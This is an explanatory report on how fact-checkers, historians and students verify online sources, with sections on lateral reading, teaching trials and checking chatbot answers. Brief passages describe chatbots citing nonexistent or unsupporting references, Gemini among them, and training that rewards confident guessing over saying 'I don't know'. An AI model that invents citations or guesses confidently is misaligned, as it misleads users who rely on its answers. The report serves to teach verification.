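# Expert Verification Practices and the Human Checking of AI Outputs

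## Two ways to check a text, and how an AI answer differs from a web page

Verifying a claim means finding out whether it is true, or at least whether its source deserves trust, before relying on it. Education researchers have watched professional fact-checkers at work to learn how they judge material on the web. Ordinary users of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now face a similar task. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, and its text can be right, wrong or a mixture. According to *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), ways to verify such text include comparing it with outside sources, consulting someone who knows the subject, and checking the references it cites.

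### Vertical and lateral reading

Readers can judge an unfamiliar text in two broad ways. *Vertical reading* means staying inside the text and examining its appearance, references, tone and argument. *Lateral reading* means leaving it early to find out what other sources say about it or its author. The terms describe movement around a browser. Wineburg and McGrew (2017) explain in *Lateral Reading* that a vertical reader's eyes go up and down one page, while a lateral reader opens new tabs along the top of the screen.

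Suppose someone who sleeps badly finds a web page recommending a herbal remedy. The page has a tidy layout, a doctor's name at the top, a coherent argument and a list of journal articles at the bottom. A vertical reader trusts the page because of these features. A lateral reader looks at the page for a few seconds, then searches for the institute that publishes it and finds a newspaper report that the remedy's maker funds the institute.

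Lateral readers do read closely, but only after deciding that a page is worth reading. In *Preparing College Students for a Digital Age*, Ziv and Bene separate that decision from the decision about how to interpret the page, which vertical readers tend to combine. Lateral reading helps with the first decision and close reading with the second. Reading a page closely when it should have been rejected is at best a waste of time.

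### Historians, librarians and fact-checkers

Asking about the author before reading the text is a habit much older than the web. In *On the Reading of Historical Texts*, Wineburg (1991) described how eight historians thought aloud while reading documents about the Battle of Lexington, the first battle of the American Revolution. This research produced three terms that history teachers still use, which Baron (2012) defines in *Understanding Historical Thinking at Historic Sites*. *Sourcing* is looking at where a document comes from before reading its body, *corroboration* is comparing documents with one another, and *contextualization* is placing a document in its time and setting.

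One of the Lexington documents shows how the three work. In April 1775 Joseph Warren, president of the Massachusetts Provincial Congress, wrote to Benjamin Franklin in London and enclosed eyewitness statements that blamed the British troops. Sourcing means asking who made a document, when and why, to judge how far to trust it. Here the author was a colonial leader who wanted British readers on his side. Contextualization adds that the colonies were struggling to hold together, which is why one historian read Warren's phrase about "sister colonies" as an appeal to the other colonies as well as to London. For corroboration, the letter can be compared with the diary of Ezra Stiles, president of Yale College, who recorded that the British commander insisted until his death that the colonists had fired first. Corroboration counts for more when the sources are more independent, so one account from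 outside Warren's campaign adds more than a stack of statements he collected himself.

When the web arrived, schools and libraries instead taught checklists adapted from criteria for choosing printed material. Mike Caulfield, who researches online information literacy, traced their history in *A Short History of CRAAP* (2018), on his blog Hapgood. In December 1978 a network of health librarians held meetings to decide how to choose printed material, and considered eight criteria: accuracy, currency, point of view, audience level, scope of coverage, organization, style and format. In the mid-1990s librarians applied similar criteria to web collections, and then began teaching them to students. *The CRAAP Test* (Blakeslee, 2004) gave the list its most memorable form: currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose, with 27 questions under the five headings. In 2019 and 2020, nearly all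 of the 50 American universities sampled by Ziv and Bene included checklists in their advice to students.

Librarians had good reason to use such criteria on books. Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025) point out in *Judging a text by its author* that publishers traditionally had reviewers and fact-checkers look at material before it appeared, while most online content gets no such review. A librarian with a limited budget was choosing among works that had mostly passed review, but a web reader may be looking at something made to deceive.

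Caulfield's example is a slick online fact-check that accused a prominent critic of the Russian government of serious reporting errors. It was recent, relevant, well written and full of quotations and sources, and its stated purpose was to check facts, so it did well under every heading of the checklist. It came from a unit of RT, formerly Russia Today, an outlet that experts regard as a Kremlin propaganda operation. The "authority" heading concerns sourcing, and a reader who took it seriously would have looked up the publisher. But checklists send readers to the page itself for the answer, and the page's owner controls what they find there. In Stanford News' *Stanford scholars observe 'experts'*, Wineburg said such materials "fit the web circa 2001".

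The alternative, lateral reading, came from professional fact-checkers. Wineburg and McGrew drew the term from a comparison of fact-checkers, historians and Stanford students evaluating live websites, and they named two further habits. *Taking bearings* is finding out who is behind unfamiliar material before reading it closely. *Click restraint* is scanning a list of search results or links before choosing which to open. Both habits closely resemble sourcing. But a historian can often begin from the attribution printed on an archive document, whereas a fact-checker treats a website's "About" page as one more claim by an interested party and looks for information about the site elsewhere on the web. Fact-checkers therefore need to know which outlets lean which way, how pages can reach the top of search results through payment or optimization, and how to search for an exact phrase with quotation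 marks.

### Two kinds of expert

A *verification expert* is someone skilled at checking claims on any subject, such as a professional fact-checker. A *domain expert* is someone who knows the subject of the claim, such as a physicist judging an answer about physics. Everyday speech and some of the research use "expert" for both. Wineburg and McGrew note that earlier studies of skilled readers recruited car enthusiasts to judge articles about engines and psychology faculty to choose sources on psychology. Those readers were domain experts, whereas the fact-checkers in Wineburg and McGrew's own study were not specialists in the topics they looked up.

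A verification expert's skill is knowing where to look and whom to believe. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports that professional norms require fact-checkers to convince readers with credible sources and evidence, and that organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network commit to shared principles and to transparency about their work. This method depends on other people having published something reliable. A domain expert can sometimes check a text without such sources. Wineburg and McGrew cite research in which mathematicians said they deliberately ignore who wrote a paper because the name would distract them from the argument. Vertical reading is a good way to check a proof for a reader who can follow every step.

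Members of one profession can also have one of the two kinds of expertise without the other. One of Wineburg's historians, a medievalist, was skilled at sourcing but knew rather little about the American Revolution. Much like the specialists, he asked what Warren was trying to achieve in his letter, and he read it as an attempt to win people in England over to the colonists' view. Without looking things up, however, he could not have said whether Warren had the facts right.

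### What changes when the text is an AI answer

Sourcing and taking bearings both assume that somebody with a name, a record and an interest is behind the text. An AI answer has no such person behind it. Readers can look up the company that built the model, but that tells them little about why the model produced a given sentence. The model's general reputation doesn't settle the matter either, because knowing that a model is right nine times in ten doesn't show a reader which answers are wrong. Often the easiest interest to trace is the user's own. Laflen (2026), in *Traditional Information Literacy Instruction Prepares Students to Evaluate AI Texts*, asked Google's Gemini for a paper arguing that buildings should do away with stairs, and Gemini supplied one. A reader who later found that paper without the prompt could easily mistake it for somebody's considered view.

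Lateral readers ask who is behind the information on a web page. For AI answers, Brandeis Library's student guide, *Generative AI and Critical Evaluation*, replaces that question with "Who can confirm this information?" Caulfield has made a similar change to SIFT, his short routine for judging material online. Simmons University lists the original second step as "Investigate the source", but for the AI version Caulfield settled on "investigate the evidence".

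The term "lateral reading" is ambiguous. Fendt and colleagues define it narrowly, as judging a source mainly by what third parties say about it while mostly disregarding the content. Laflen's definition also includes checking whether other sources support the information. For a web page, the two usually go together, and the narrow kind is quicker. For an AI answer, the narrow kind leaves readers with almost nothing to assess except any sources the answer cites, so they have to rely mostly on checking the claims.

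Readers can't judge an answer's accuracy by its polish either. Misspellings and amateurish graphics once gave readers some reason to doubt a website, as Ziv and Bene observe, though the makers of misleading sites soon learned to avoid them. A chatbot writes fluent, orderly prose whether or not the content is correct. Wineburg and Ziv (2025), in *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words*, relay an explanation for the confident tone from researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT: in training, "I don't know" earns the same score as a wrong answer. If both earn nothing and a correct answer earns a point, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, so training rewards guessing over admitting ignorance.

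An AI answer can also mix true and false statements, so no single verdict covers all of it. A verdict on a website's publisher applies, roughly, to everything on the site, which is a large part of why lateral reading is fast. One of Laflen's students asked ChatGPT to define "end of use", a term from the study of electronic waste. Parts of the definition were accurate, but others belonged to a related term, "end of life". The student had known neither term and noticed the confusion only after comparing the definition with other sources. The Brandeis guide therefore tells readers to break an answer into separate statements and check each one. This step, which can be called *claim splitting*, makes the check more exact but multiplies the work.

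Citations should help, since they lead from the answer to documents that do have authors. But an answer may cite nothing, cite sources that don't exist, or cite real sources that don't support its claims. Gemini's paper against stairs ended with references to three publications by well-known bodies, and two of the publications did not exist as cited. The third, a World Health Organization report on disability, was real, but it did not call for an end to stairs or propose lifts and ramps instead. Apart from the oddly brief references, nothing in the text revealed these problems, and Laflen concludes that close reading could not have established them. A domain expert who already knew the report might have objected at once. Anyone else would have to open it and read it. A search can show in seconds that a report exists, but checking whether it supports the sentence that cites it takes longer.

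The tools have changed since the first chatbots. The Brandeis guide, written in 2023, shows Microsoft's Bing chatbot attaching different footnotes to identical sentences, which suggests that the sentences did not come from the footnoted sources. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes search engines built on language models that commonly link to the full text of a reference document, and other systems that display extracts from documents as supporting evidence. Such links make the lateral step easier to begin, but they also raise the old problem of whether the check is independent of the answer. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) explains that Microsoft's Copilot bases its responses on the results of a Bing search. A user who checks a Copilot answer by running the same search may land on the same pages the answer came from, and agreement would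 then confirm only that Copilot had copied them faithfully.

Fact-checkers developed their habits on web pages that had owners. An AI answer has no owner to check, but a reader can still compare it with the rest of the web. Three questions need evidence. The first is which habits carry over to AI answers, and in what form. The second is how much work they take when one answer may contain a dozen claims that each need a search. The third is where they fail, either because nobody has yet published anything reliable on the claim or because only a specialist could judge it.

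## Observation: fact-checkers, historians and students at work

Wineburg and McGrew compared fact-checkers, historians and students in 45 recorded sessions. Most earlier research had described how ordinary users read online, but Wineburg and McGrew wanted to see what skilled readers do. Historians were an obvious choice because they "sleuth for a living," as Wineburg told Stanford University (2017). But most historians still work with printed documents in archives, so the researchers added professional fact-checkers, who work mainly on a screen. They also recruited students young enough to have grown up with the web.

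### The sessions

The ten historians all held doctorates and taught at colleges or universities in California or Washington state. The ten fact-checkers worked for well-regarded news and political fact-checking organisations, eight of them in New York or Washington, DC. The 25 students were in their first year at Stanford, which rejected 95% of its applicants in 2016, and all reported spending at least four hours a day online.

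Each participant worked through six tasks in about 45 minutes, thinking aloud while software recorded the screen. The websites were live, and the researchers kept reminding participants that they could open new tabs and do whatever they normally would. Most tasks were limited to a few minutes because people rarely spend longer on a web page. Wineburg and McGrew cite Microsoft research in which visitors spent no more than 70 seconds on 80% of about 206,000 pages.

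The researchers scored each participant's conclusions against a rubric. Two coders separately scored about a quarter of the material and agreed 92% of the time. The 2017 paper describes three tasks in detail: comparing two medical organisations' articles on bullying, finding out who was behind a website about the minimum wage, and finding out who paid for a lawsuit.

| Average result | Fact-checkers (10) | Historians (10) | Students (25) |
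|---|---|---|---|
| Bullying: score for the breakaway organisation's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Bullying: score for the mainstream organisation's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Bullying: time on the breakaway site's landing page, for those who left it | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| Minimum wage: score before any hint (out of 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Minimum wage: time to find the site's parent organisation | 51 s | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
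| Lawsuit: time to find the funder | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |
| Lawsuit: score (out of 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

### Two organisations of pediatricians

The American Academy of Pediatrics is the largest professional organisation of pediatricians in the world, with 64,000 members, and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College has an estimated 200 to 500 members and one full-time employee. The names are easy to confuse, and both websites have a professional-looking logo and a motto.

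Participants had up to five minutes to judge an article about bullying on each site. The Academy's article described a symposium on what puts children at risk of bullying, including weight, income and sexual orientation. The College's article advised schools against programmes that focus on any particular group of students. Participants earned two points for a specific, correct description of an organisation, one for a vague description, and none for a wrong conclusion, such as treating the two as equally trustworthy.

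All ten fact-checkers got full marks on both sites and judged the Academy more reliable. Five of the historians would not clearly choose between the two. Sixty percent of the students chose the College, and only three of the 25 worked out how the organisations' positions differed.

One fact-checker, whom the paper calls Checker C, finished his evaluation in less than two minutes. After eight seconds on the College's page, he searched for the organisation's name and opened its Wikipedia entry, which described the split of 2002 and linked to a *Boston Globe* story and to reports by two advocacy groups. After a minute and twenty seconds he went back to the article. This time he stopped at a phrase in the abstract about singling out no group, and took it as a coded reference to gay students and students of colour. He said he would never have known this from the article alone.

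The times for leaving the landing page omit the two historians and nine students who never left it, so they understate the gap between the groups. However, leaving the landing page did not always mean leaving the site. Checkers A and D both said they first opened the College's own "About" page. The historians' times also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 103 seconds around an average of 88, so a few slow readers probably account for much of that average.

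The list of references at the bottom of the College's article impressed the historians most, and seven of the ten mentioned it. "These are all academic journals," said Historian L, and Historian E said much the same. But four of the ten references led elsewhere: one to an online dictionary, two to Yahoo News blogs and one to the Alliance Defense Fund, a conservative Christian legal group. In a passage in MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do*, Wineburg later traced the mistake to scholarly publishing, where "overlapping safeguards" protect against dishonest citation.

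Students paid more attention to appearance. One liked the bullet points and the lack of advertising. Another saw the ".org" in the address and thought a government agency might have subsidised the site, although ".org" is not evidence of government funding.

### Who is behind minimumwage.com?

In the second task, participants read an article on minimumwage.com that used Denmark as a warning that higher wages would raise food prices and reduce employment. The site's "About" page identified it as a project of the Employment Policies Institute, which it described as a nonprofit that sponsors nonpartisan research. Neither organisation's website disclosed that both were the work of Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels. Participants had five minutes to evaluate the site. Those who had not reached the institute's website by then got a hint that somebody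 else was paying for minimumwage.com, and three more minutes to find out who.

Checker A looked at the article for six seconds, clicked "About" and found the institute's name. She opened the institute's website in a new tab, spent three seconds on its home page and read its description of itself, which she called "profoundly not helpful". Just over half a minute into the task, she was searching Google for it. She read the snippets under the results, skipped the first four links and chose an entry on SourceWatch, a wiki about lobbying and public relations. She learned from it that a PR firm had set up the institute as one of several front groups.

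She then checked what she had read on SourceWatch. The entry quoted a *New York Times* reporter who had visited the institute and seen no sign that it had an office. One minute and 27 seconds into the task, she followed the footnote to a National Public Radio story. She used the browser's "find" command to jump to the institute's name instead of reading the story. Just over two minutes in, she had concluded that the institute had no office or employees of its own and that its staff worked for the PR firm. She returned to minimumwage.com only after reaching this conclusion.

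Historian K also tried to read laterally. About a minute into the task, she opened a new tab and searched for the website's name. But she typed only *minimum wage.com*, with a space, and Google returned a full page of results from the organisation she was trying to investigate. She added the word *conservative?* and got another page of unhelpful results. She then went back to the site and opened its "Research" section to judge the quality of its work.

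According to Wineburg and McGrew, Historian K should have put the name in quotation marks and added a phrase such as "who is behind". Checker A's search also had a better starting point, because she had already taken the institute's name from the "About" page and journalists had written about the institute. Historian K had the right idea, but her search failed because she lacked the technique, and several of her colleagues had similar trouble with basic searches.

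Many students never began such a search, and 80% spent none of the first five minutes finding out who was behind the site. One spent two minutes playing with an interactive map of wages and unemployment, longer than he had spent on the article. Wineburg and McGrew call this kind of clicking "fluttering", in which students move quickly from page to page, guided by curiosity or layout.

The fact-checkers found the institute in 51 seconds on average. The historians took 3 minutes 40 seconds and the students 5 minutes 18 seconds, and they would have taken longer without the hint, which six of the ten historians and four-fifths of the students needed. All ten fact-checkers went on to identify Berman or his firm, after an average of 3 minutes 25 seconds. Six historians and 40% of the students also did so, but took about twice as long.

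### Who paid for the lawsuit?

In 2012, nine California students, including Beatriz Vergara, sued the state over its teacher tenure rules. Participants read a short printed news story about the case, then had five minutes to find out who had paid the students' legal fees of more than a million dollars. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who had founded the organisation Students Matter. Both Students Matter and the teachers' unions had published web pages about the case, so searches returned both campaign material and news.

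This time the students were fastest and the fact-checkers slowest, though the 26-second gap was small compared with the variation within each group. The fact-checkers scored higher because the rubric rewarded verification. Participants got full marks if they found Welch's name in an established source, such as the *Los Angeles Times*, and confirmed it in another. Those who took the name from a single questionable source got one point out of four.

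Student 17 found the name in 34 seconds on a website created by a teachers' union federation, and moved on without remarking on who ran the site. Checker D took 50 seconds. She reworded her first search, then practiced click restraint, spending nearly 20 seconds looking through the results before clicking on anything. She skipped the first three links, which all belonged to Students Matter, and the union's site. She opened Wikipedia and three news reports in background tabs so that the list of results stayed in front of her. Wikipedia had Welch's name, and she used the "find" command to confirm it in a *Washington Post* article.

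Student 17 gave the correct name but scored one out of four, because the site had a stake in the case and nothing the student did would have caught a wrong name. The task therefore measured how well participants supported their answers more than how often they were right.

Historian N's mistake was more scholarly. He went from Wikipedia to the original court filing, where a historian writing about the case might well begin, and spent nearly three minutes on it. The filing did not mention Welch, and when time ran out, he could say only that the students had a well-funded legal team.

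### What the fact-checkers knew how to do

These sessions show several separate skills, and a reader can have some of them without the others:

- Taking bearings before reading closely. On the pediatricians' websites, the fact-checkers did this every time, the historians about a quarter of the time and the students hardly ever.
- Click restraint. The fact-checkers often looked through the whole first page of results, and sometimes the second and third, before they chose a link.
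- Phrasing a search so that it brings up other people's accounts of an organisation rather than the organisation's own pages.
- Searching within a page. Checkers A and D used the "find" command to confirm a single fact in a long article that they had no need to read.
- Opening links in new tabs, which makes it easy to compare sources and return to the results.
- Knowing the sources, and knowing that "nonprofit" is a tax status and no guarantee of neutrality.

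Wineburg and McGrew attribute many of the historians' and students' errors to the *representativeness heuristic*, the habit of judging something by how closely it resembles a typical example. The College's page looked like a medical article, so readers treated it as one. Lateral reading is also a shortcut, but a more reliable one. They compare it with a rule of three yes-or-no questions for deciding which patients with chest pain should go to a coronary care unit. That rule sent fewer heart attack patients to ordinary beds by mistake and nearly halved doctors' false alarms.

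These observations cover only the first few minutes of a fact-checker's work. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* lists the five steps into which the ethnographer Lucas Graves divided professional fact-checking: choosing a claim, contacting the person who made it, tracing its origin, dealing with experts and showing their work to readers. Nobody in Wineburg and McGrew's study had time to interview a speaker or a specialist, so the sessions show how fact-checkers decide what to trust for the moment, which takes less work than publishing a verdict.

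Historians did better on at least one question closer to their own work. In *Internet or Archive?*, McGrew compared how fact-checkers, historians and college students researched a contentious historical and political claim online, and identified successful approaches among the historians as well as the fact-checkers. The 2017 sessions also included a web search on a historical question, so McGrew may have been describing the same people. If so, some historians who struggled to judge an unfamiliar website could still find reliable information efficiently on a historical question.

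### What knowing the subject adds

The fact-checkers managed without knowing much about bullying or wages. In *Factual accuracy and trust in information*, Lucassen and Schraagen (2011) studied almost the reverse: some readers knew the subject but had to judge a text on the spot. They recruited 657 Dutch and Belgian internet users, mainly through online forums. They classed 317 participants as car experts, because these people worked in the car industry or had cars as a hobby, and the other 340 as novices.

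Each person read one article of about 600 words from the Dutch Wikipedia, on V-shaped engines, boxer engines or twin turbos. Some read the original. Others read a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into a quarter of the concepts, half of them, or half of them and the opening definition. In one altered passage, the researchers wrote that V-shaped engines take up more space than other designs, when people choose them because they take up less. Two garage owners who compared the original and altered statements could tell which were correct 92% of the time.

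Readers saw the article as a picture, so its links did not work, and they could not return to it once they had moved on. They then said whether they trusted the information, yes or no. As the errors increased, trust among the car experts fell from 82% for the original article to 79%, 71% and 65%. The corresponding figures for novices were 70%, 60%, 69% and 73%, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

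The reasons people gave fit this pattern. Among those who explained their answer, 38% of the experts referred mainly to the facts in the article or to what they already knew, compared with 7% of the novices. The novices relied more on the writing, the references and their opinion of Wikipedia. Subject knowledge also increased trust when the article deserved it, since experts trusted the original more than novices did.

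The effect was modest and only just statistically significant. Nearly two-thirds of the car experts still trusted an article that was wrong about half of what it covered. In the University of Twente's *Blind faith in Wikipedia*, Lucassen attributes this to people scanning articles superficially and usually believing what they read. The participants had little reason to read more carefully, since nobody had told them beforehand that they would be judging the article's accuracy. Some of the "experts" may also have been hobbyists who knew little about engines. As a group, though, the experts specifically mentioned 62% of the errors.

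Wikipedia is a useful test because its reputation, like a chatbot's, does not show whether a given text is right. Lucassen (2013), in *Trust in Online Information*, calls this the "Wikipedia-paradox" because the overall quality is high but anyone can edit an article, so readers still have to judge each one. Knowing about engines or looking up individual claims would have helped readers judge the altered articles, but looking up Wikipedia itself would have added little.

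The car study does not show whether an enthusiast reading closely would do better or worse than a fact-checker searching the web. Lucassen and Schraagen did not ask anyone to check the articles against other sources, and Wineburg and McGrew did not recruit specialists in the subjects of their websites.

### How far the results reach

Two of the ten historians, H and S, worked much as the fact-checkers did. They left minimumwage.com's landing page after an average of 26 seconds, while the other eight took more than two minutes. Because groups of ten are small, this result is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 3% to 56% of historians, and that range assumes a random sample, which this was not. Wineburg and McGrew acknowledge that a sample two or three times as large might have given different results.

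The gaps between fact-checkers and historians on the College's site and on minimumwage.com are still too big to be easily explained by chance. The lawsuit is weaker evidence, because the working paper reports a significant difference there only between the fact-checkers and the students. The paper also gives the same overall test statistic, 27.5, for the lawsuit and the College's site, although the lawsuit scores were much closer together, so one of the two figures is probably a copying error.

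The choice of websites matters more than the sample size. Full marks on minimumwage.com required naming a PR firm that neither website mentioned, so the rubric favoured people who looked elsewhere. That is fair for testing how people deal with sites that hide their owners, which are common. But none of the three tasks included an honest site that nobody had written about, or a bad article from a respected publisher, where looking up the source might have led readers to the wrong conclusion. The researchers call for studies of whether these strategies work across other topics, sites and searches.

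The comparison also does not show why the fact-checkers were good at this, because it does not separate the effects of age, daily practice and professional caution. The fact-checkers were on average 13 years younger than the historians, and they spent their working days checking things on a screen, in jobs where a mistake could get them fired. The comparison also cannot show whether other people would improve if they were taught the same habits.

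### Did the fact-checkers only collect opinions?

The American College of Pediatricians replied in November 2017 with *Commentary on a Stanford University Study*. Its primary author, Den Trumbull, had also written the bullying article that participants judged. Trumbull argues that the fact-checkers were "opinion checkers" who glanced at the text, read what Wikipedia and hostile advocacy groups thought of the organisation, and then judged the organisation instead of the article. He says real fact-checking means scrutinising a text and its references, which the historians and students had mostly done. He adds that the Stanford paper had not been peer reviewed and that its authors were biased.

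The complaint about peer review no longer applies, because a later version, *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (McGrew and Wineburg, 2019), appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Teachers College Record*. The complaint about bias is harder to dismiss. The working paper calls the College's stance "virulently anti-gay", and a reader who shares the College's views on the family might distrust a rubric by the same authors. But the College's size, age and reason for the split are matters of fact, and readers of any political persuasion would want to know them before treating the College as the voice of American pediatricians.

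The claim that the fact-checkers ignored the text is also only partly true. Checker C went back to the article and understood it better for having looked elsewhere. In Kappan, a magazine for educators, the Stanford researchers write that the fact-checkers generally returned to read the original page more closely after examining other sites. Checker A is a better example for Trumbull, since she barely read the article about Denmark.

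Trumbull is also wrong to say that the historians and students scrutinised references, which would have meant opening them or at least reading the list carefully. Three of the historians described the College's references as if they all came from professional or academic journals, when four out of ten did not. Historian M trusted the article partly because a doctor had signed it and because she supposed other members of the College had reviewed it. She checked neither point and never left the landing page.

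The best reply is that the researchers asked participants how far to trust each website as a source of information about bullying, and facts about the source bear on that question. Criticising the author would be a poor answer to an argument that readers could assess directly, but most readers cannot assess research on bullying in five minutes. A sensible rule, from an opinion piece in eJewishPhilanthropy, is to start by asking who made a claim and why, unless you already know the topic deeply.

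Other people's comments about a source can also include the results of checks that the reader has no time to do. Francis Collins, a former director of the National Institutes of Health, complained that the College had taken language from one of his books out of context. His complaint is in a sense an opinion about the College, but he knew what the book said, and it bears directly on whether readers can take the College's references at face value.

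Part of the objection still holds, because nothing Checker C found shows whether schools should avoid singling out groups in anti-bullying programmes. Trumbull cites a 2016 article by Thomas Lickona in support of that advice, and somebody would have to read the research on those programmes to know whether the advice is sound. A small, partisan organisation can be right about a question that a large professional body gets wrong. Similarly, restaurants and hotels have an obvious interest in low wages, but their paying for the minimumwage.com article doesn't make its claims about Danish prices false.

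Lateral readers also depend on the sources they consult, and some consult very few. Historian S decided that the College was "a heavily ideological site" after clicking on a headline from Breitbart, a right-wing news site, about the College's reaction to a ruling on same-sex marriage. Wineburg and McGrew count him among the two historians who did well, and his conclusion was right, but one headline is weak evidence for it. Historian H reached much the same conclusion after noticing a link to the evangelical organisation Focus on the Family on the College's own "Resources" page. Checker A had stronger evidence because she kept searching until she found a reporter who had visited the institute and looked for its office.

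## Trials: what non-experts gain from searching and from being taught

A trial can show whether teaching has an effect, because researchers teach one group, leave a comparable group untaught and give both the same test. In a meta-analysis, Fendt and colleagues averaged the results of 64 such studies, with 17,120 participants in all. All 64 tried to improve how people judge the credibility of sources, and 14 taught lateral reading. The rest taught sourcing, historians' ways of reading documents, or the comparison of several documents on one subject.

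### The average effect of teaching

The studies used different tests, so Fendt and colleagues converted the results to a common measure called *g*. This is the gap between the average scores of the taught and untaught groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. The average *g* was 0.42 overall. If scores follow a bell curve, the average taught person did better than about 66% of the untaught group, compared with 50% if teaching had made no difference. For lateral reading, the average *g* was 0.55, which corresponds to about 71%.

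Any one course could do much better or worse than that. The *prediction interval* is the range in which the effect of a new, similar study should fall 95% of the time. For lateral reading, it runs from -0.34 to 1.44, so a school that starts a course might see a very large gain, no gain or a loss. On these figures, roughly one such study in ten would have an effect below zero. The average effect is more certain, probably between 0.35 and 0.75, but a school's result also depends on its particular course, teachers and students.

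Lateral reading's lead over the other methods is statistically weak. It came out 0.18 ahead of the other three combined (*p* = .093). If the methods were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least this big about 9% of the time. Most researchers call a result significant only below 5%, but Fendt and colleagues set their limit at 10% to reduce the risk of missing real effects, so they count the lead as significant. The studies also differed in their participants, tests and settings, any of which could account for part of the gap.

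Teaching had a larger average effect on search behaviour, such as looking for other accounts of an event (0.51), than on credibility judgments, such as telling a reliable source from an unreliable one (0.29). Fendt and colleagues describe the effects on different skills as comparable, yet their own analysis found this difference significant even at the usual 5% limit. One likely reason is that people taking a course on searching practise what a search test measures. Untaught people can also earn credit on a judgment test by guessing right.

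Unpublished failures may have inflated these averages. Fendt and colleagues think this unlikely, although one of their corrections lowered the overall effect from 0.42 to 0.36. In another check, about half of the effects they collected were statistically significant, but the model they used estimated that only about 16% of all the tests researchers had run would be. A gap like that usually suggests that nonsignificant results went unpublished.

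### Six lessons in a Nebraska school district

An internet connection alone does little for untrained readers. *Students Are Easily Duped Online. We Can Teach Them Better* (Wineburg, 2023) describes a test in which 3,446 high school students could search the web while they judged a video that supposedly showed people stuffing ballot boxes in the 2016 Democratic primaries in the United States. Only three students traced the footage to Russia, where it was filmed, although a few keywords would have led them to articles from the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes that explained this.

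In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021) tested whether ordinary teachers could improve on this. They compared 271 students who had six lessons on evaluating online sources, as part of a compulsory government course, with 228 who took the usual course. Teachers gave the lessons, each 50 minutes to an hour long, over three months. According to Sawchuk (2020), in *A ‘Good News’ Story*, the study covered six high schools, and the researchers randomly chose half of them to use the lessons.

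The researchers had first tried a draft of the lessons on 441 students in a West Coast district. Scores rose, but the students' answers and conversations with their teachers persuaded the researchers to teach fewer strategies more thoroughly. The revised lessons gave more time to lateral reading.

In the third lesson, the teacher plays a vertical reader. The teacher points out the ".com" address, plain design, simple bullet points and bright red "Donate" tab on the Against Malaria Foundation's website, all of which might make students suspicious. The students then look the foundation up in groups and learn that it is a well-respected British charity, which the charity evaluator GiveWell rates as highly cost-effective. Next, they look into a tweet by Joseph Mercola, a doctor with more than 280,000 followers, and find out that he sells controversial supplements and that the US Food and Drug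 Administration has warned him three times about illegal medical claims. Because one of the two sources turns out to be reputable, students cannot judge both correctly by distrusting everything.

In an early analysis of about 460 students, those who had the lessons gained about 2.5 points on a 14-point test, while the others gained just over half a point. Wineburg later wrote that the lessons had "nearly doubled" students' ability to make wise choices compared with their peers, but the difference in points gives a better idea of the size of the effect. An advantage of about two points is worthwhile after six hours of teaching, though it doesn't make students as skilled as fact-checkers.

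Lateral reading may not account for all of that advantage. In one of the six test tasks, students judged a climate change website sponsored by fossil fuel companies, and they had to leave the site to discover the sponsorship. In another, they had to explain why an article "presented by" the Bank of America might not be a trustworthy account of young people's spending habits, which they could do by reading the page carefully.

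The study also assigned whole schools at random, so chance differences between the groups are more likely than if the 499 students had been assigned individually. There are only 20 ways to divide six schools into two groups of three, so one school with unusually keen teachers could noticeably affect the result. The researchers who wrote the lessons also ran the study. They found preliminary evidence that Black students and students who did not speak English at home improved less than their classmates, so the average may not describe the benefit for everyone.

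### A college civics course

In *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues report on a similar course for first-year students at an urban public university with open admission. Five classes (136 students) learned fact-checking as part of a civics course, and four other classes (94 students) took the civics course without it. Each of the four instructors taught both versions, so differences between teachers are less likely to explain the result.

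Over three sessions, the students learned four "moves": look for trusted coverage of a claim, find the original version, investigate the source, and start again if the search leads nowhere. They spent three more sessions practising these moves on material about immigration, and had three homework assignments. Before and after the course, all the students judged four online items and explained their verdicts. The items included a photograph of deformed flowers said to come from near the Fukushima nuclear plant, a clinic's article recommending baking soda for cancer, and a true story about a school district that armed its students with rocks.

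Students earned one point for reacting to the content and two for saying that they would want to investigate. They earned three for a search that ended in the wrong verdict, and four for a search with the right one. The two groups started out level, at 1.21 and 1.22 points on average. Afterwards the taught students averaged 2.22 and the others 1.15. The share of answers with full marks differed by type of problem:

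| Searched and reached the right verdict, after the course | Taught students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| News story, true or invented | 43.7% | 1.1% |
| Photograph offered as evidence | 28.7% | 1.1% |
| Health or science story | 24.3% | 0.0% |
| Claim from a campaign or trade group | 14.2% | 1.2% |

The taught students in the civics course got full marks on about one problem in four, and the others on almost none. That is about 35 times as well, but multiples make gains from such a low starting point look bigger than they are. Wineburg also gives a gain as a multiple, citing a Canadian study in which seven hours of teaching led to a sixfold increase in the use of fact-checking techniques.

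The scoring also favours the method that the course taught. A student who rightly dismissed the baking soda cure without searching could get at most two points, so the gap in scores overstates the gap in correct verdicts. But students got credit for finishing the test regardless of their score, so they had little reason to search unless it had become a habit.

Homework seems to have helped, since the odds of a higher score rose by a factor of about 1.6 with each additional assignment a student attempted. But students chose how much homework to do, and those who did all of it may simply have been more conscientious.

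### How long the advantage lasts

The college students took their second test about two weeks after the last class, and Brodsky and colleagues did not follow them after that. Two newer studies tested people again after a delay, and neither found a lasting advantage.

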